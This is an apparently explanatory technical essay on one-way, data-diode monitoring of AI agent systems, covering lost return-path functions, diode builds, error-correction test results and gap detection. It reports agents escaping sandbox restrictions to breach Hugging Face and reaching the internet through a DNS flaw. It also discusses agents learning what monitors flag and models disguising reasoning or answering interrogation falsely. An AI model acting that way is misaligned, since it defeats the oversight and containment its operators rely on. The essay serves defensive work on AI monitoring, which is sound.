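# Operational costs of monitors that cannot send anything back to the system they watch

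## What a return path does for a monitor

A one-way monitoring system carries records out of an AI system to the people or programs that watch it, and sends nothing back. Engineers have used similar arrangements around nuclear plants and classified networks for decades, usually with a data diode, a network device whose hardware can pass data in only one direction. The idea appears mostly in proposals for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out how third parties could check AI companies, suggests diodes that continuously emit a small amount of information agreed in advance. An auditor could then confirm that a data centre is still running an audited model and has not switched to training an unaudited one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes diodes in the design of facilities meant to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers, but acknowledges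 that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access limit where the design makes sense.

Much of the difficulty of operating a monitor without a return path comes from losing functions it would ordinarily perform by sending messages, often without anyone noticing them.

### From the agents to the monitor

The watched system is the AI model or group of agents under observation, together with its tools and servers. An exporter on its side collects reasoning text, tool calls, logs and measurements, and sends these records, called telemetry, over a link, which may be a single optical fibre. At the far end, a receiver takes in the packets (the small blocks into which a network divides data), checks them and writes them to storage. The monitor then reads the records and judges them. A return path is any channel through which the monitor's side can send information to the watched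 system's side. An ordinary network connection includes one by default.

A monitor can have several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain that starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally human responders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports monitoring of frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

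For a sense of scale, take a watched system of 1,000 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second. A token is a word or a piece of one, and takes about 4 bytes to store. Each agent therefore produces 200 bytes a second, and the whole group produces

1,000 × 50 × 4 = 200,000 bytes a second, or 200 kB.

That comes to about 17 GB a day. These are round, invented numbers, and they count only the text that the agents write. The contents of the files they open would add to the total, as would any recording of a model's internal activity. A gigabit link can carry 125 MB a second, some 600 times as much as the text requires, so for text alone, bandwidth does not make a one-way monitor hard to run.

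### Hardware, software and policy

An operator can make the link one-way in hardware, in software or by policy. These options look the same in normal operation but differ when a person or an agent has broken into the machines.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a data diode built for about $70 from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter, while some commercial products cost more than $100,000. The sender's transmit port feeds the splitter. One output of the splitter runs to the receiver, and the other loops back to the sender's own receive port, because the sender's equipment will not start a connection unless it detects incoming light. The receiver's transmit port has no fibre attached and is covered with electrical tape. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou,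 2022), a study of the control networks that run power systems, describes industrial diodes that work on the same principle. Their makers remove the transmitter from one side and the matching receiver from the other, so data can physically travel only one way, and most such devices contain no firmware to attack.

A firewall inspects traffic and drops whatever its rules forbid. An administrator can write a rule that drops everything heading towards the watched system, but that rule is data inside a program. Story and den Besten decline to call a firewall a data diode because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software could change the rules. An administrator's mistake could also let that traffic through, and Chan and Zhou note that firewalls are prone to configuration errors.

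OpenAI failed to contain its models in two incidents in 2026. In July, its agents got past the network restrictions around a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts as saying that standard restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and reached the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. These incidents are only indirect evidence about return paths, because they involved models reaching out and not a monitor writing in, but they show that software barriers can fail against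 the kind of system a monitor would watch.

An organisational policy that forbids staff and programs to write to the watched system is even weaker, because the cables, accounts and permissions would all still let them. It may be adequate against carelessness, but it doesn't stop someone with a stolen password.

If an attacker controls every program on the monitor's side, the protection depends on what blocks the return path. If only a policy forbids the monitor from sending, the attacker can ignore it and start sending. A firewall is harder to get past because the attacker must first find a flaw or a gap in the rules, but that may be possible in software. With a diode, the attacker has no light source that points back toward the watched system. Taking over the exporter as well would not help, since no program on either machine can add the missing fibre.

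That guarantee covers only one cable. Story and den Besten's test machines had two other connections, an Ethernet cable through which the sender controlled the receiver and a wired link to the campus network. This setup was sensible for measuring packet loss, but in a real deployment either connection could serve as a return path, and the diode would protect nothing.

### Why designers remove it

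Designers remove the return path so that nobody can use the monitor to attack the system it watches. An intruder who captures the monitor, or an untrustworthy AI monitor, can misreport what it reads but cannot issue commands or send the agents instructions. Chan and Zhou make this argument for power grids, where compromised computers outside the diode cannot send false commands to the equipment inside. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, makes it for industrial safety systems, which outsiders can then view without being able to interfere. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the same argument to AI servers. Removing the return path also prevents the watched system from learning from the monitor's responses. An agent that receives a query after some actions and not after others could work out what the monitor looks for and avoid it. *The 2026 Singapore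 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of a more direct form of this problem, in which developers who use a monitor's outputs as a training signal risk making the monitor less reliable, and a system under pressure to produce acceptable reasoning may learn to disguise its reasoning. A diode only partly prevents this, because staff can still carry the monitor's verdicts back into training by hand.

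### What goes with it

On an ordinary two-way network, a monitor can request lost data again, request context, query the model, and change what the exporter collects. It can't do any of these without a return path.

The most basic use of a return path is to request missing data, and it is the use people most easily forget they rely on. Suppose the exporter numbers its packets and puts 1,400 bytes in each. The receiver gets packets 4,101, 4,102 and 4,104, and sends back a short message listing 4,103 as missing. The exporter resends that packet from its buffer, and the records show no gap. In the 1,000-agent example, a packet of that size could hold seven seconds of one agent's output. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, makes such repairs automatically. A diode leaves no route for the request, so senders fall back on UDP, a simpler protocol that transmits without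 waiting for a reply. Packets do go missing in practice, and Story and den Besten traced nearly all of their losses to a receiving program that fell behind.

Without a return path, some routine network exchanges also fail. Computers on a local network normally discover each other's hardware addresses by sending a request and waiting for a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address by hand. Programs that require TCP also need replies. Chan and Zhou describe how commercial diodes supply them. A proxy on the sending side returns the handshake and acknowledgements that the sender expects and pushes the data across the one-way link, while a second proxy opens a new connection on the far side. The sender's software works unmodified, but the acknowledgements it receives confirm only that the nearby proxy took the data. They would look the same if the fibre beyond that proxy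 had come loose.

A monitor requests context when something looks odd. Suppose it reads that agent 612 has deleted a directory, which might be sabotage or tidying-up that a user asked for. On a two-way network, the monitor requests the agent's original instructions, a listing of the directory and the agent's last hour of output, and the exporter's side returns them from storage. An hour of one agent's text is only 720 kB. OpenAI's investigative agent does similar work after the reviewing model flags something. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, it can check the purpose of an evaluation, read transcripts from across the watched agent's context windows (the stretches of text a model can take in at once) and reconstruct the order of events. This needs a return path if the transcripts are stored on the watched system's side, because a one-way monitor can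 only look up transcripts it already has.

Interrogation means putting questions to the monitored model and using its answers as evidence. For example, a monitor asks agent 612 why it deleted a directory, and the agent replies that the files were temporary. The monitor asks how it knew that, then repeats the question with one detail of the situation changed and compares the answers. This differs from reading telemetry, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates the two, listing monitoring during training and deployment under one heading and stress-testing through adversarial auditing under another. Interrogation also needs a more intrusive return path. A simple program at the exporter can handle a request for a lost packet without any agent seeing it, but a question has to enter the model's input. The answer may also be false. *The Singapore Consensus* raises the possibility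 that models whose stated reasoning is unfaithful could fool overseers by saying one thing and doing another. Interrogation is therefore weak as proof, though a false answer that contradicts the logs is still useful.

A return path also lets a monitor change what it receives. After the deletion, the monitor instructs the exporter to send complete tool outputs, instead of only tool names, for agents 600 to 650 over the next two hours. Monitoring systems have many other settings that somebody will eventually want to adjust, such as how much activity to sample and how often to check it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI passes a random 5% of the activity its probes have cleared to the next layer of review, that frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) skip the probes, and that the company is moving towards checks on those runs at least every 30 minutes. In the 1,000-agent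 example, 30 minutes of activity amounts to 90,000 tokens per agent. A monitor that already holds all the records can change these settings on its own side. If the exporter does the sampling, the monitor has to send it a message to change them, and without a return path the original settings remain until someone with access to the watched system's side reconfigures the exporter.

A monitor that can only read can still be useful. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system, and Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The system was working from recordings, so it detected the escape without questioning the agents. However, OpenAI already knew about the incident and had the records, which made the test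 easier than monitoring a live stream with missing data.

### Stopping the system

None of the four functions includes the power to stop the agents. Operators can stop them by a separate route, and the people who can do this need not be the ones who read the telemetry. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures, ensure that operators can isolate systems or halt a test, and give agents short-lived credentials that someone can quickly revoke. An operator can cut power or withdraw a credential without the monitor sending anything over the telemetry link. In the September incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. A one-way monitor could raise the same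 alert on its own side, but a responder there would need another way to reach the run.

Strictly speaking, that responder is a return path. So is an engineer who reads the monitor's findings and then logs in to the watched system, and even a bare shutdown gives the surviving agents a hint about what the monitor flags. Chan and Zhou's diode design also depends on people to communicate feedback when analysis outside the protected network calls for action inside it. They consider this less than optimal, but they are also wary of adding a reverse channel to the diode, because they find it highly uncertain that the modified device would keep its advantages over an ordinary firewall.

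## Recovering lost telemetry without retransmission

Requesting a missing packet is the easiest to replace of the functions a monitor loses with its return path. The exporter can send spare data in advance, whether or not it turns out to be needed. How much it has to send depends on how packets are lost. A few percent extra is plenty when they are lost one at a time, but can be nearly useless when dozens are lost together, and Story and den Besten found that a real diode often loses them in clusters.

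### How TCP repairs a loss

TCP numbers every byte in a connection. Each acknowledgement from the receiver carries the number of the next byte it expects, which confirms that all earlier bytes have arrived. If a packet goes missing, that number stops advancing, and the exporter resends the unacknowledged bytes when a timer runs out. Under the IETF's current internet standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, if resending keeps failing, the exporter should warn the application after at least three attempts and keep trying for at least 100 seconds before it closes the connection.

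Acknowledgements also control how fast the sender transmits. Each one includes a "window", the number of further bytes the receiver will accept, which normally reflects the free space in its buffer. A receiver that falls behind can shrink the window to zero, and the sender then stops, apart from occasional probes to check whether the window has reopened. The IETF standard allows the window to stay at zero indefinitely, for example when a printer runs out of paper. TCP senders must also slow down when the network seems congested.

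TCP cannot open a connection across a bare diode because its opening message gets no reply. The sender repeats the message for at least three minutes, then gives up without having sent any telemetry. The proxies that Chan and Zhou describe get round this, but the link between them is still one-way. In *Design for a TCP/IP transparent FPGA-based network diode*, a master's thesis on a diode that handles TCP in hardware, Kerkhof (2021) reports that proxy computers permanently lose data when their buffers are too small or their software fails. The thesis treats the diode as two TCP connections with a buffer between them, which fills up when the outgoing connection is slower than the incoming one. After simulating various settings, Kerkhof recommends doing without congestion control to keep the buffer small, assuming the operator controls the network on the trusted side.

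The sender uses UDP across the diode, which has no inherent congestion control (Eggert, Fairhurst and Shepherd, 2017, *UDP Usage Guidelines*). Someone therefore has to choose a sending rate in advance, and the exporter will keep to it whether or not the receiver can keep up.

### Slower sending and bigger buffers

The operating system holds packets that reach the receiver in a buffer until the receiving program reads them. On Linux this buffer holds 213 kB by default. A gigabit link at full speed fills it in 1.7 milliseconds, so a program that pauses for two milliseconds to write to a disk can start losing packets. The text from the 1,000 agents in the earlier example arrives at 200 kB a second and would take about a second to fill the buffer.

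Story and den Besten tested their $70 diode by sending one gigabit (125 MB) of random data through it 10,000 times for each configuration and comparing digests of the data sent and received. Their baseline program was deliberately simple, with 44 lines of core code and no protection against loss, so a single missing packet spoiled a transfer. On Linux, 18,484 of 400,000 transfers failed, and the operating system recorded a receive buffer overflow in all but eight of those failures. A receiving program that read too slowly caused 99.99% of the packet loss. The fibre, the converters and the rest of the system together lost about one packet in 50 million.

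Most remedies are ordinary programming. The receiving program should use one thread (a strand of a program that runs alongside others) to read from the network and another to write the data out, so a slow disk does not delay reading. Larger packets help on Linux because the program has fewer to handle. The exporter can send more slowly, and the operator can enlarge the buffer. The table shows the share of transfers that succeeded with separate threads and the average time each took.

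| Data in each packet | 213 kB buffer, 500 Mbit/s | 213 kB buffer, no rate limit | 8.4 MB buffer, no rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,472 bytes | 100%, 7.33 s | 9.85%, 1.32 s | 99.99%, 1.32 s |
| 9,216 bytes | 100%, 3.03 s | 99.36%, 1.32 s | 99.99%, 1.32 s |
| 65,507 bytes | 100%, 2.45 s | 99.95%, 1.31 s | 99.99%, 1.31 s |

With a rate limit, transfers were reliable at every packet size, but those with small packets took more than five times as long because the sender paused after each packet. The larger buffer removed nearly all the failures without slowing transfers. Story and den Besten treat it as a special case because changing it on Linux requires administrator rights and they wanted results that would carry over to phones. The operator of a monitor owns the receiver and can change the setting, so a larger buffer is probably the easiest fix for this purpose.

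Slower sending did not always help. When one thread did the reading and writing, 99.61% of transfers succeeded with no rate limit and only 32.62% at 500 Mbit/s. It isn't obvious why. On Macs, with a 213 kB buffer and small packets, at least 99.6% of transfers failed at every rate tested, while an 8.4 MB buffer brought success to 100%. The largest packets were sometimes less reliable than smaller ones. macOS also discards outgoing packets when its network software isn't ready for them, so every transfer failed when there was no rate limit. Linux makes the program wait instead. An operator would have to test the machines they plan to use at the data rates they will handle.

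Existing tools do not always take these precautions. Netcat, a common tool for sending data between computers, succeeded in only 93.89% of transfers. It reads and writes in a single thread, and its transfers failed when, and only when, the receive buffer overflowed.

An ordinary network splits a 65,507-byte packet into about 45 pieces, and the receiver loses the whole packet if any piece fails to arrive. In the 1,000-agent example, losing one such packet loses a third of a second of text from all the agents, compared with 7 milliseconds for a 1,400-byte packet.

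### Sending everything more than once

The simplest protection is repetition. *The Use of Forward Error Correction (FEC) in Reliable Multicast* (Luby, Vicisano and colleagues, 2002) describes a "data carousel", in which the sender keeps cycling through the same packets. It needs no channel back to the sender, and operators sometimes use it for satellite transmission. However, a receiver that misses a packet has to wait a whole cycle to get it again, and most of the traffic is packets the receiver already has.

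Story and den Besten wrote the program Pydiode after studying the baseline results. It collects 100 packets into a chunk and, by default, sends the whole chunk twice. The two copies of each packet are 100 places apart, so a run of up to 100 lost packets cannot include both. If the program sent each packet twice in a row instead, two adjacent losses could destroy both copies.

| Sending rate | Linux, sent once | Linux, sent twice | macOS, sent once | macOS, sent twice |
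|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Mbit/s | 100%, 2.54 s | 100%, 5.02 s | 100%, 3.21 s | 100%, 6.32 s |
| 750 Mbit/s | 99.89%, 1.74 s | 100%, 3.40 s | 100%, 2.18 s | 100%, 4.25 s |
| 1 Gbit/s | 99.74%, 1.35 s | 100%, 2.64 s | 100%, 1.65 s | 100%, 3.18 s |
| No limit | 99.62%, 1.21 s | 100%, 2.35 s | – | – |

No transfer failed when pydiode sent everything twice, and transfers took about twice as long. On Linux, sending everything twice at full speed was slightly quicker than sending it once at 500 Mbit/s. The spacing of 100 packets between copies doesn't leave much margin. Clusters of lost packets on the Macs ran from 13 to 80 packets, but one Linux transfer with the baseline program lost 109 packets close together. A longer chunk would widen the margin, but the second copy would arrive later.

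Agents' text takes up so little of the link's capacity that sending a second copy adds almost no load. Recordings of a model's internal activity could take up much more, and sending those twice might not be possible.

### Erasure codes

Forward error correction uses bandwidth more efficiently because one extra packet can replace any one packet that goes missing from a group. The simplest version adds a parity packet. If four packets have the first bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sender sets the first bit of a fifth packet to 1 when the number of ones is odd and to 0 when it is even, so here it is 1. If the third packet is lost, the receiver has 1, 0 and 1 from the remaining data packets and 1 from the parity packet. The missing bit must be 1 to make the number of ones in the data odd. Repeating this for every bit rebuilds the whole packet.

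One parity packet repairs only one loss. The sender could arrange 100 packets in a ten-by-ten grid and add a parity packet for each row and each column, 20 in all. But four losses at the corners of a rectangle would be unrecoverable, because each affected row and column would be missing two packets. Luby and colleagues warn against such schemes unless the designer has thought about which patterns of loss are likely.

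An ideal erasure code has no weak patterns. It turns *k* data packets into *n* packets, and the receiver can rebuild the original data from any *k* of them. Most such codes send the data packets unchanged and add *n* − *k* repair packets, so the receiver has no decoding to do unless something is missing. If each packet goes missing independently with probability *p*, the receiver fails to complete a block with probability

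P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n − k.

Here *i* is the number of lost packets, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose them from the *n* packets. The sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1 because the receiver can recover the data after losing up to *n* − *k* packets. The next table applies the formula to a block of 100 data packets on a hypothetical link that loses 1% of its packets at random.

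| Sent for each 100 data packets | Chance that the block is incomplete |
|---|---|
| No extra packets | 63% |
| 1 repair packet | 27% |
| 5 repair packets | 0.07% |
| 10 repair packets | about 1 in 58 million |
| A second copy of every packet | 1% |

Ten repair packets work far better than 100 duplicates because a repair packet can replace any missing packet, while a duplicate can replace only the one it copies.

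Practical codes have to approximate this ideal with a reasonable amount of computation. Reed–Solomon codes, the best-known family, meet it exactly, but Luby and colleagues put their practical limit at blocks of a few hundred packets, because the computation needed for encoding and decoding grows quickly with block size. RaptorQ allows much larger blocks but has a small chance of failure. *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery* (Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues, 2011) specifies a code that handles up to 56,403 data symbols in a block, where a symbol usually fills one packet. The encoder can produce as many repair symbols as needed.

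The RaptorQ standard limits how often a decoder may fail. For a block of K′ symbols, including any padding, a decoder that has received exactly K′ symbols may fail on average at most once in 100 attempts. With one more symbol the limit is once in 10,000, and with two more it is once in a million. For a 500-packet block, two extra packets are 0.4% of the data, so RaptorQ needs very little more data than an ideal code. The limits assume that the received symbols are a random selection of all those the encoder could have made. They apply only to symbols that arrive, so the sender must still ensure that enough of them do.

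A return path makes it easy to choose how much repair data to send. *RC-UDP*, by Mtibaa, Good and colleagues, describes a system that uses codes of the same family and keeps sending repair data until the receiver acknowledges a block. If many packets went missing, it then waits briefly before starting the next block. In simulations without deliberately added losses, it sent an average of only 3.85% extra data. In *Janus*, Esaulov, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed amount of repair data suits a changing network badly, and their system for moving large scientific datasets adjusts the number of repair packets as the loss rate changes. An exporter behind a diode can't make this adjustment because only the receiver can count the missing packets, so it must always send enough repair data for periods of heavy loss.

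One feature of *Janus* works without feedback. The system sorts data by importance and gives the most important data the most protection. In one illustration, it adds four repair packets to every four packets of the top level but only one to every seven of the bottom level. An exporter could treat tool calls as the top level and bulky recordings as the bottom one. Someone would have to decide beforehand which records matter most, and an investigation may later depend on other records.

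### Bursts and interleaving

The formula assumes that each loss is independent, which makes it unreliable when losses cluster. Suppose a link still loses 1% of its packets, but in runs of 20, with one run in every 2,000 packets. Each block again has 100 data packets and 10 repair packets. A run that falls inside one block loses twice as many packets as the code can replace. A run that straddles two blocks still makes one of them fail, unless it splits exactly ten and ten. About one block in 18 fails, although the formula predicts one in 58 million for the same average loss.

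Interleaving protects against runs of lost packets by spreading the losses across several blocks. The exporter takes ten blocks and sends a packet from each in turn. A run of 20 losses then removes only two packets from each block, and the code can recover from a run of up to 100. The amount of extra data doesn't change. However, ten blocks of the agents' text hold 7 seconds of output, and the receiver may have to wait that long before it can repair a gap. The exporter can limit this delay to the missing text by assigning each new packet to the next block in rotation, sending it immediately, and adding the repair packets at the end.

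Bursts of packet loss can make transfers fail despite repair data in Lidi, the French cybersecurity agency's program for one-way transfers. Lidi uses RaptorQ and by default divides data into blocks of 734,928 bytes. Each block takes about 500 packets of up to 1,468 bytes, and the default 2% repair data adds about ten more. In 10,000 transfers with that setting, 79 lost packets to an overflowing buffer, and 71 of those failed. The failed transfers lost a median of 57 packets, while the eight that succeeded lost a median of 2.5.

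Each transfer used about 85,000 packets in 170 blocks, with some 1,700 repair packets in all, so a loss of 57 packets was less than 0.1%. If the 57 losses had occurred at random, the chance that any block lost more than ten would have been less than one in ten billion. Story and den Besten infer that the losses fell mostly within the same block, where only ten repair packets could help. In theory, interleaving six blocks would have spread 57 adjacent losses at nine or ten to a block, which the default setting could just repair. Story and den Besten instead tried raising the amount of repair data.

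| Repair data | Repair packets per 500-packet block | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| 10% | 50 | 99.53% | 1.19 s |
| 25% | 125 | 99.95% | 1.35 s |
| 50% | 250 | 100% | 1.61 s |
| 100% | 500 | 100% | 2.14 s |

At 50%, 93 transfers lost packets, with a median of 52 losses, and the code repaired every one. Transfers took 45% longer than at the default setting. The extra traffic is large for so little loss, and nearly all of it goes to blocks that lost nothing.

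UDPcast, an older program, uses a different erasure code on groups of 128 data packets. Each cell below gives the share of transfers that succeeded and the average time.

| Repair packets per 128 data packets | 500 Mbit/s | 750 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.62%, 2.61 s | 76.99%, 1.90 s | 77.97%, 1.60 s | 78.79%, 1.61 s |
| 8 | 99.78%, 4.03 s | 99.05%, 3.19 s | 96.67%, 2.78 s | 96.63%, 2.79 s |
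| 16 | 99.99%, 4.45 s | 99.87%, 3.41 s | 99.61%, 2.98 s | 99.63%, 2.99 s |
| 32 | 100%, 5.09 s | 100%, 3.98 s | 99.88%, 3.52 s | 99.91%, 3.52 s |

Eight repair packets add only 6% to the data, but at full speed they made transfers 73% slower. The computing seems to have slowed transfers more than the extra data did, and it may also have caused some of the losses that the code then had to repair. Without repair packets, any lost data packet made a transfer fail. About 21% of those transfers failed, averaged over the four rates, so roughly that share lost packets. With eight repair packets, 49% of transfers lost packets. Story and den Besten advise developers to check whether error correction is making the receiving program less responsive and so increasing the loss.

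### Whether error correction is worth having

From these results Story and den Besten conclude that forward error correction "is neither necessary nor sufficient". They are right that it is not sufficient. UDPcast with 8 or 16 repair packets failed at every speed they tried, and lidi failed at its default setting and at two higher ones. But error correction can work well when there is enough of it. Lidi became reliable at 50%, and at that setting it was the fastest reliable program, taking 1.61 seconds compared with 2.35 for pydiode, 2.45 for the baseline program and 3.98 for UDPcast.

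The claim that redundancy isn't necessary rests on the baseline program, which completed all 10,000 transfers at 500 Mbit/s without any. Those transfers carried as much data as 1,000 agents would write in 72 days. This is good evidence that a well-written receiver matters more than a clever error-correcting code, but it doesn't show that losses never happen. After 10,000 successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). The test machines were also running little else. The researchers turned off automatic updates and, on the Macs, disabled video wallpapers and stopped the search index from reading the experiment's logs. A monitor's receiver, however, may have to index and analyse records while it collects them.

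Some rare losses had nothing to do with the receiving program. At one packet in 50 million, the agents' 12 million packets a day would suffer one such loss every four days on average, although the losses would probably come as larger gaps further apart. Someone copying a file can check the digest and run the transfer again, but a monitor with no return path can't request a resend, so a stream that runs for months seems to need some redundancy. If telemetry takes up a small part of the link, sending everything twice, with the copies well spaced in time, is easier to get right than forward error correction. An erasure code is worth its complexity when the telemetry would fill a large part of the link.

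A security team would also want to read whatever program handles the incoming packets, because the watched system might send malformed ones to attack the receiver, and a diode does not stop them. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of Python and depends only on the language's standard library. UDPcast has 7,709 lines of C. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own, but it relies on outside packages with another 887,355. Lidi's use of RaptorQ may also infringe Qualcomm patents.

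### Re-sending from a store

No practical amount of redundancy inside a short block will cover a receiver that goes down for an hour. When Story and den Besten sent long streams between Mac minis, a computer's operating system failed after 35, 48 and 71 hours in different runs. An erasure code could bridge a short outage if the exporter spread each block over a longer time. With 25% repair data and blocks that take five minutes to send, the agents' text would survive a one-minute outage, because the receiver would still get four-fifths of the packets, which is all it would need. It might wait five minutes to recover the missing minute, and covering an hour this way would mean waiting several hours.

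For longer outages, the exporter needs to keep a copy of what it has sent. Cogent DataHub, a commercial program for moving industrial data, keeps this copy in a store on the sender's side. According to its documentation, nothing can guarantee zero loss through a diode because the receiver cannot send acknowledgements back. After an outage, a user manually moves the store's starting point to a time before the loss, and the program resends everything from there. The receiver gets some records twice and can use sequence numbers to discard the duplicates.

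Suppose the receiver is down from 02:10 to 02:25. Someone on the monitor's side notices and calls a colleague who has access to the exporter. The colleague sets the store back to 02:05, to be safe, and the exporter re-sends the 20 minutes up to 02:25. Sending those 240 MB takes about four seconds at 500 Mbit/s. Storage isn't much of a burden either, since a week of the agents' text takes up 121 GB. The hard part is finding someone with the right access at 02:30. From the call, the watched system's side also learns which period the monitor missed, so the operator may prefer to re-send a whole day.

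Re-sending a backlog strains the receiver more than the live stream does. A day of text equals 138 of the transfers in Story and den Besten's tests. If it were sent at comparable speeds, about eight of those transfers would arrive damaged at netcat's failure rate, and about one would at the rate for lidi's default setting. Someone who re-sends a backlog as fast as the link allows could easily create new gaps while filling the old one.

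Restarting the connection can lose data too. The Cogent DataHub documentation explains that the sender cannot tell when a failed receiver has recovered, so it must refresh the connection periodically, and everything sent between the failure and the next refresh is lost. Turning off authentication avoids the wait because the receiver then accepts data without the sender identifying itself again. However, the receiver also accepts data from anyone who can reach it, which matters less on a private fibre with one sender than on a shared network. The documentation also lists SSL encryption as unavailable across a hardware diode.

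A slow carousel, in which the exporter re-sends every record once an hour for a day, would avoid most of the telephone calls. For the agents' text, this would bring the total to 5 MB a second, or 4% of a gigabit link. A receiver that had been down overnight would pick up what it missed within an hour of restarting. This only works for telemetry that is small compared with the link, and for outages shorter than the period over which the exporter repeats records. Otherwise, recovery is manual and can't begin until someone on the monitor's side notices that records are missing.

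## Detecting missing records

Only the receiver can detect records lost across a data diode, and it can use only the data that arrives. The exporter therefore has to send extra information about its records so that the receiver can work out what it should have received.

### Sequence numbers

A skipped packet number shows that a packet is missing, but the receiver can't always treat it as lost straight away. If the exporter sends everything twice or interleaves its blocks, the packet may still arrive or be recoverable. The receiver should wait until the last copy or repair packet is due before recording a gap.

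A packet's number doesn't show which agents' records it contained, so the exporter should also number each agent's records separately. If agent 612's record numbers jump from 88,409 to 88,431, then 21 of its records are missing. If the packet numbers have no gap at the same time, the records were probably lost before the exporter put them into packets.

IPFIX, a standard for sending summaries of network traffic to a collector, counts records in a similar way. Under *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, 2013), each message sent over UDP carries the total number of data records that the exporter sent before it in that session. If a message numbered 5,000 contains 20 records, the next should be numbered 5,020. If the next is numbered 5,060, 40 records are missing, however many packets carried them. Each message also gives the time it left the exporter, which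 helps to date the gap. The count returns to zero after about 4.3 billion records, which would happen every 50 days if each of the 1,000 agents produced one record a second. The receiver must not mistake this for a restart.

The count does not include IPFIX templates, which describe the layout of the data records, so a lost template leaves no jump even though the collector can't interpret the records that depend on it. The count also excludes records that an overloaded exporter discards before sending. An optional IPFIX report gives the number of these unsent records and the times of the first and last ones dropped. This report helps detect losses from overload, but not records that an exporter omits deliberately.

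The receiver also cannot tell from a jump in the numbers alone what caused it. Claise lists possible causes including an overloaded exporter or collector, an exporter restart, congestion, and an attacker injecting false messages. The receiver can check for its own overload because the operating system counts the packets it discards when the receive buffer overflows. In Story and den Besten's Linux tests, this count nearly always matched the number of missing packets exactly. If the two counts differ on a monitor's receiver, a slow receiving program does not account for all the missing packets.

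### The end of a transfer

A sequence number reveals a loss only when a later packet arrives. If packet 4,104 is the last one the exporter sends and it goes missing, the receiver has an unbroken sequence that ends at 4,103. If a cable comes loose, the sequence likewise ends without a gap, however many packets are lost afterward.

The simplest way to decide that a transfer has ended is to wait until packets stop arriving. The baseline program stops after 200 milliseconds without a packet, and netcat waits a full second. Story and den Besten first tried 100 milliseconds, but some transfers on the Macs ended too early because macOS groups timers together and does not always run them on time. Even a well-chosen timeout only determines when the program stops, so the data may still be incomplete.

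IPFIX over UDP has no step for opening or closing a session. The exporter starts and stops sending, and the collector may discard its session state after a period of silence set by the operator. A monitor should still keep the last sequence number, because if the stream resumes without restarting its count, the monitor can use that number to work out how many records went missing.

An exporter can instead mark the end of a transfer explicitly. Pydiode finishes with packets that each contain a SHA-256 digest of everything sent, a 32-byte fingerprint that would almost certainly change if any of the data did. The receiver calculates its own digest and compares the two. This detects missing or damaged data anywhere in the transfer, including at the end, but doesn't show where the fault is. In Story and den Besten's diagram, Pydiode sends each chunk of three packets twice, then sends six copies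 of the digest. If the same pattern holds for the default chunk of 100 packets, it would send 200 copies, and a short burst of losses could not remove them all.

Programs that wait for a particular packet can wait forever. In the diode tests, lidi's receiver never exited after a failed transfer, so the researchers used a separate command to stop it after 60 seconds. According to lidi's user documentation, which may describe a different version from the one tested, streams have start and end markers, but the receiver can't easily tell what happened when packets are missing or out of order. Lidi therefore has two timers, one that makes the receiver decode an incomplete block with whatever has arrived, and another that closes the session when blocks stop coming. The documentation also includes a warning that losing one block loses the whole current session. An operator who sent a day of telemetry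 as a single session could lose far more than the missing block, so shorter sessions would be safer.

One of the UDPcast receivers was still running several hours after its transfer should have finished. When the researchers ran the sending program again, the receiver exited normally and returned the code for success. They infer that it had missed the "hello" packet that opens a transfer. However, the same problem occurred in an experiment that sent an additional hello packet, and they did not find a solution. The sender could not have detected the problem, since it expects no reply in UDPcast's one-way mode, according to Debian's *udp-sender* manual page. A script that checked only the receiver's exit code would have recorded a success several hours late.

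UDPcast has timeouts that may limit such a wait. According to Debian's *udp-receiver* page, one makes the receiver quit if it detects no sender within a set time, and another does so if packets stop arriving during a transfer. The second applies only after transmission has started, so it probably wouldn't help a receiver that missed the opening packet. An operator should set both and have a separate program check that the receiver is still writing records, because a hung receiver may be unable to raise an alarm.

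### Checks during a stream

A monitor's stream may run for months, so a digest at the end would come too late. The exporter could send one every minute, together with the number of records it covers. A minute of text from the 1,000 agents is 12 MB, so an extra 32 bytes hardly matter. If the receiver calculates its digest from the stored file rather than the incoming packets, the check also covers errors in writing to disk. But a single missing record makes the two digests for that minute differ, and the receiver can't tell from the digest alone which of the other records are intact.

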